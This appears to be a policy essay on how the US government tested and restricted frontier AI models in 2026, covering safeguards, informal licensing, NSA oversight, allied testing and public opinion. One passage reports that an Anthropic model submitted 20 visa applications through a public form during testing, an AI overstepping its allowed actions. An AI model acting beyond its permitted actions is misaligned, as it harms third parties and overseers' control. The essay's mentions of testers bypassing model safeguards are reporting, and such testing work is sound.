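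The government cleared Mythos 5 before Fable 5, even though Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted defenders, while Fable 5 went to anyone with an account, so the danger depended at least as much on who the users were as on what the model could do.

This dispute was about safeguards, and everyone involved agreed that the models were very good at hacking. Economic theory suggests that such disputes will become more common. In the earlier worked example, a test for dangerous abilities was worth nothing when the chance of danger was 50%. If most new leading models can hack well, officials learn more by testing whether the safeguards hold than by testing for hacking ability.

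Suppose a model is certainly dangerous without safeguards, and there is a 10% chance that criminals will get past them and cause a loss of 1,000. Releasing it has an expected loss of 100. Withholding it has a loss of 150, so release is the better choice if nobody runs a test. A test that catches 80% of weak safeguards and passes 90% of good ones would flag the model 17% of the time. If the developer withholds flagged models, the expected loss is 0.17 × 150 = 25.5, plus 0.1 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 20 for weak safeguards that the test misses. The total is 45.5, so the test reduces the expected loss by 54.5.

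Every model has safeguards that somebody can break at least once, so officials who require unbreakable safeguards will fail every model. The developer will then always withhold its model, for a loss of 150, which is worse than having no test. Anthropic's objection is therefore a good argument against requiring perfect safeguards. It doesn't show that Fable 5's safeguards were good enough, and nobody outside the talks can tell whether they were, because the government published neither a standard nor a result.

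### Defenders who lost their tools

Two days after the restriction took effect, more than a hundred cybersecurity and technology executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the administration to lift it. They wrote that it had "taken the best models away from defenders" without any real risk to justify it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Earlier in June, Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations, many of which were using it to find flaws in their own software. The restriction conflicted with the order Trump had signed that month, which was meant to get such tools to more defenders.

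The executives went too far in denying any real risk, since testers had repeatedly bypassed the safeguards of earlier models. But they were right that the restrictions were certain to hurt defenders, with only an uncertain benefit. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, told Bloomberg Government that blunt restrictions could slow repairs and split up security teams, which often include foreign staff. Letting vetted defenders keep their access from the first day would have avoided much of this harm. The government adopted something similar two weeks later.

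Benno Kass, the Commerce Department's spokesman, replied that officials had worked to keep America ahead in AI "while safeguarding our security". That is a reasonable account of the aim, and 19 days is a short time to resolve a new kind of dispute. But Kass did not explain why officials could not have settled the rules first.

The episode may also make companies less willing to cooperate. An anonymous legal expert quoted by Bloomberg Government asked why a developer would volunteer its models for testing if it thought the results were inaccurate and officials might still act on them. Voluntary testing is especially vulnerable to this problem because companies with the most to hide have the strongest reason to decline.

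### Licensing in practice

On 26 June OpenAI released a preview of its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners and gave their names to the government, which had asked it to limit the launch. Chief executive Sam Altman called the decision "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the company the "green light" for a broad release, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Later that month CNBC reported that officials were also deciding which companies could use the newest models, as reposted in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

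The centre-left Center for American Progress argues that these steps together amount to licensing without a law. OpenAI could have refused, but it had just seen the government shut down a rival's best models. The think tank worries that an administration could use this power to punish critics or favour friends, for instance by giving one party's campaign early access to a model. It offers no evidence that this has happened, and it accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate.

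Critics from other camps also worry about discretion. On the day Trump signed the order, Adam Thierer called its voluntary character a "continuing fiction", while Senator Bernie Sanders dismissed the order as voluntary and said it did almost nothing to protect Americans, as Lennett reports. Events in June fit Thierer's description better. The James Madison Institute had warned in May that later administrations would use any regulatory choke point as a political tool.

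The White House denies that it licenses models, and an official told CNBC that it does not approve companies' releases. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* says the administration is working "hand-in-hand with American industry", in contrast to Biden's "top-down" approach, and is not picking winners and losers.

The denial is correct in law, since OpenAI could have refused to talk to officials first without breaking any rule. But for a company's managers, the arrangement differs little from a licence. In some ways a licence would be better for them, because a licensing law usually includes written criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal. The system has been lighter than licensing in another respect, since GPT-5.6 was delayed by about two weeks and companies kept releasing leading models through the autumn.

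People who object to informal pressure disagree about what should replace it. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Just Security published a piece calling the order's classified benchmark a "sturdy foundation" that the administration should make binding. De Mooy wants a model to be released by default when the review period ends, unless officials name the legal power they are using to block it. De Mooy's proposal would be useful even without a new law, because it would make officials explain a delay.

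### One agency sets the standard and applies it

The NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models exceed it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that nobody outside the agency can catch its errors. It proposes that non-profit research centres with government contracts, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the tests, and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. These centres have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't rely on AI companies for money. But they depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be better at finding technical mistakes than at resisting the agency.

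Another problem is that the NSA both protects American computers and breaks into foreign ones. A model that finds unknown flaws helps with both jobs, and the agency may prefer to keep some flaws secret. The order partly addresses this by requiring the director to consult other officials, including the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps hospitals and utilities defend themselves. But Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA had no visible part in the task force the White House set up in the autumn.

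### Allies, company heads and a new duty to report

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until American officials had tested them. A senior official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems first, "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic did not give UK AISI its Mythos 5.1 model.

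A short head start for American defenders is a sensible aim, but keeping out a second group of testers weakens the tests. In the earlier example, one group caught about 52% of dangerous abilities. Two equally good groups working independently would catch 77%. Real testers miss many of the same things, so the gain would be smaller, but UK AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra had just revealed behaviour that OpenAI's own had not. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request (Rozen, 2026, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models, Telegraph says*). British testers thus lost and regained access within about three weeks, without any change in the models or in British law.

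On 29 September Trump signed an accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk. The companies promised strong internal controls, an outside auditor to check that they work, and a board committee at each company to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The text adds that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

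Auditors can check whether a company follows its own procedures, which UK AISI and CAISI have rarely done. But audits are a poor substitute for capability tests, because a company can follow every procedure and still miss what its model can do.

The administration's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, was stricter about accidents. In October Anthropic told the State Department that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form during testing. The task force responded that developers had a national security obligation to report and repair security incidents. It named no penalty for companies that don't comply, according to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*.

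A duty to report naturally complements testing before release. No capability threshold for hacking would have caught a model that filled in visa forms, since that takes no special skill. But without a penalty or a clear legal basis, the duty relies on companies' fear of what else the government might do, as the voluntary tests have since June.

Control has also moved towards the White House. ABC News said in 2026 that CAISSI's staff would report to the White House, although the centre belongs to the Commerce Department. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the task force adopted its charter in mid-October. In November it discussed standards for developers and ways to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). Testers close to the president can get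 a decision quickly, but they may find it harder to publish a result that embarrasses the administration or a company it favours.

### What the public wants

Americans support checks on AI by large margins. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology think tank, 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed AI's development. Only 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. About seven in ten wanted independent experts to test AI for safety. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, an AP-NORC poll from October 2026, found that 64% of adults held this view, including majorities of both parties, while 8% thought AI was developing too slowly.

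The Gallup result is the most informative of these because the question mentioned a drawback. It doesn't show how long a delay people would accept, or whether they would want the government to be able to stop a release. It does suggest that secrecy is unpopular as well as inconvenient for developers, since people who want independent experts to test AI are unlikely to be satisfied with a classified test run by an intelligence agency.

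### The cryptography disclosure

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, they named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies brought forward their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

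They had told the American government first. On 2 December, before the announcement, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the same switch. American officials had also briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*. According to the Financial Times, the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

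Mythos had already shown that hacking by AI models was a danger, but finding mathematical flaws in cryptography is a different and much rarer skill than finding mistakes in software. The o1 results had shown signs of such a skill, but on far easier puzzles. Officials who had tested only for what Mythos could do might have missed this skill. The 2023 argument for early testing therefore still applies, even to models from companies that the government now watches closely.

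The case also supports the Action Plan's reasoning. The discovery was useful without anyone blocking a release, because network operators could start replacing the weak algorithms. If open-weight models trail by the usual few months, operators have at least that long before anyone can download a model that might find the same weaknesses, but replacing cryptography across banks, governments and hospitals usually takes years.

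But the developers made this discovery, and they chose whom to tell and when. The order promises up to 30 days' access only for models that a company plans to release to trusted partners. These models were still unreleased, so the government's early warning depended on two companies' willingness to share what they had found.
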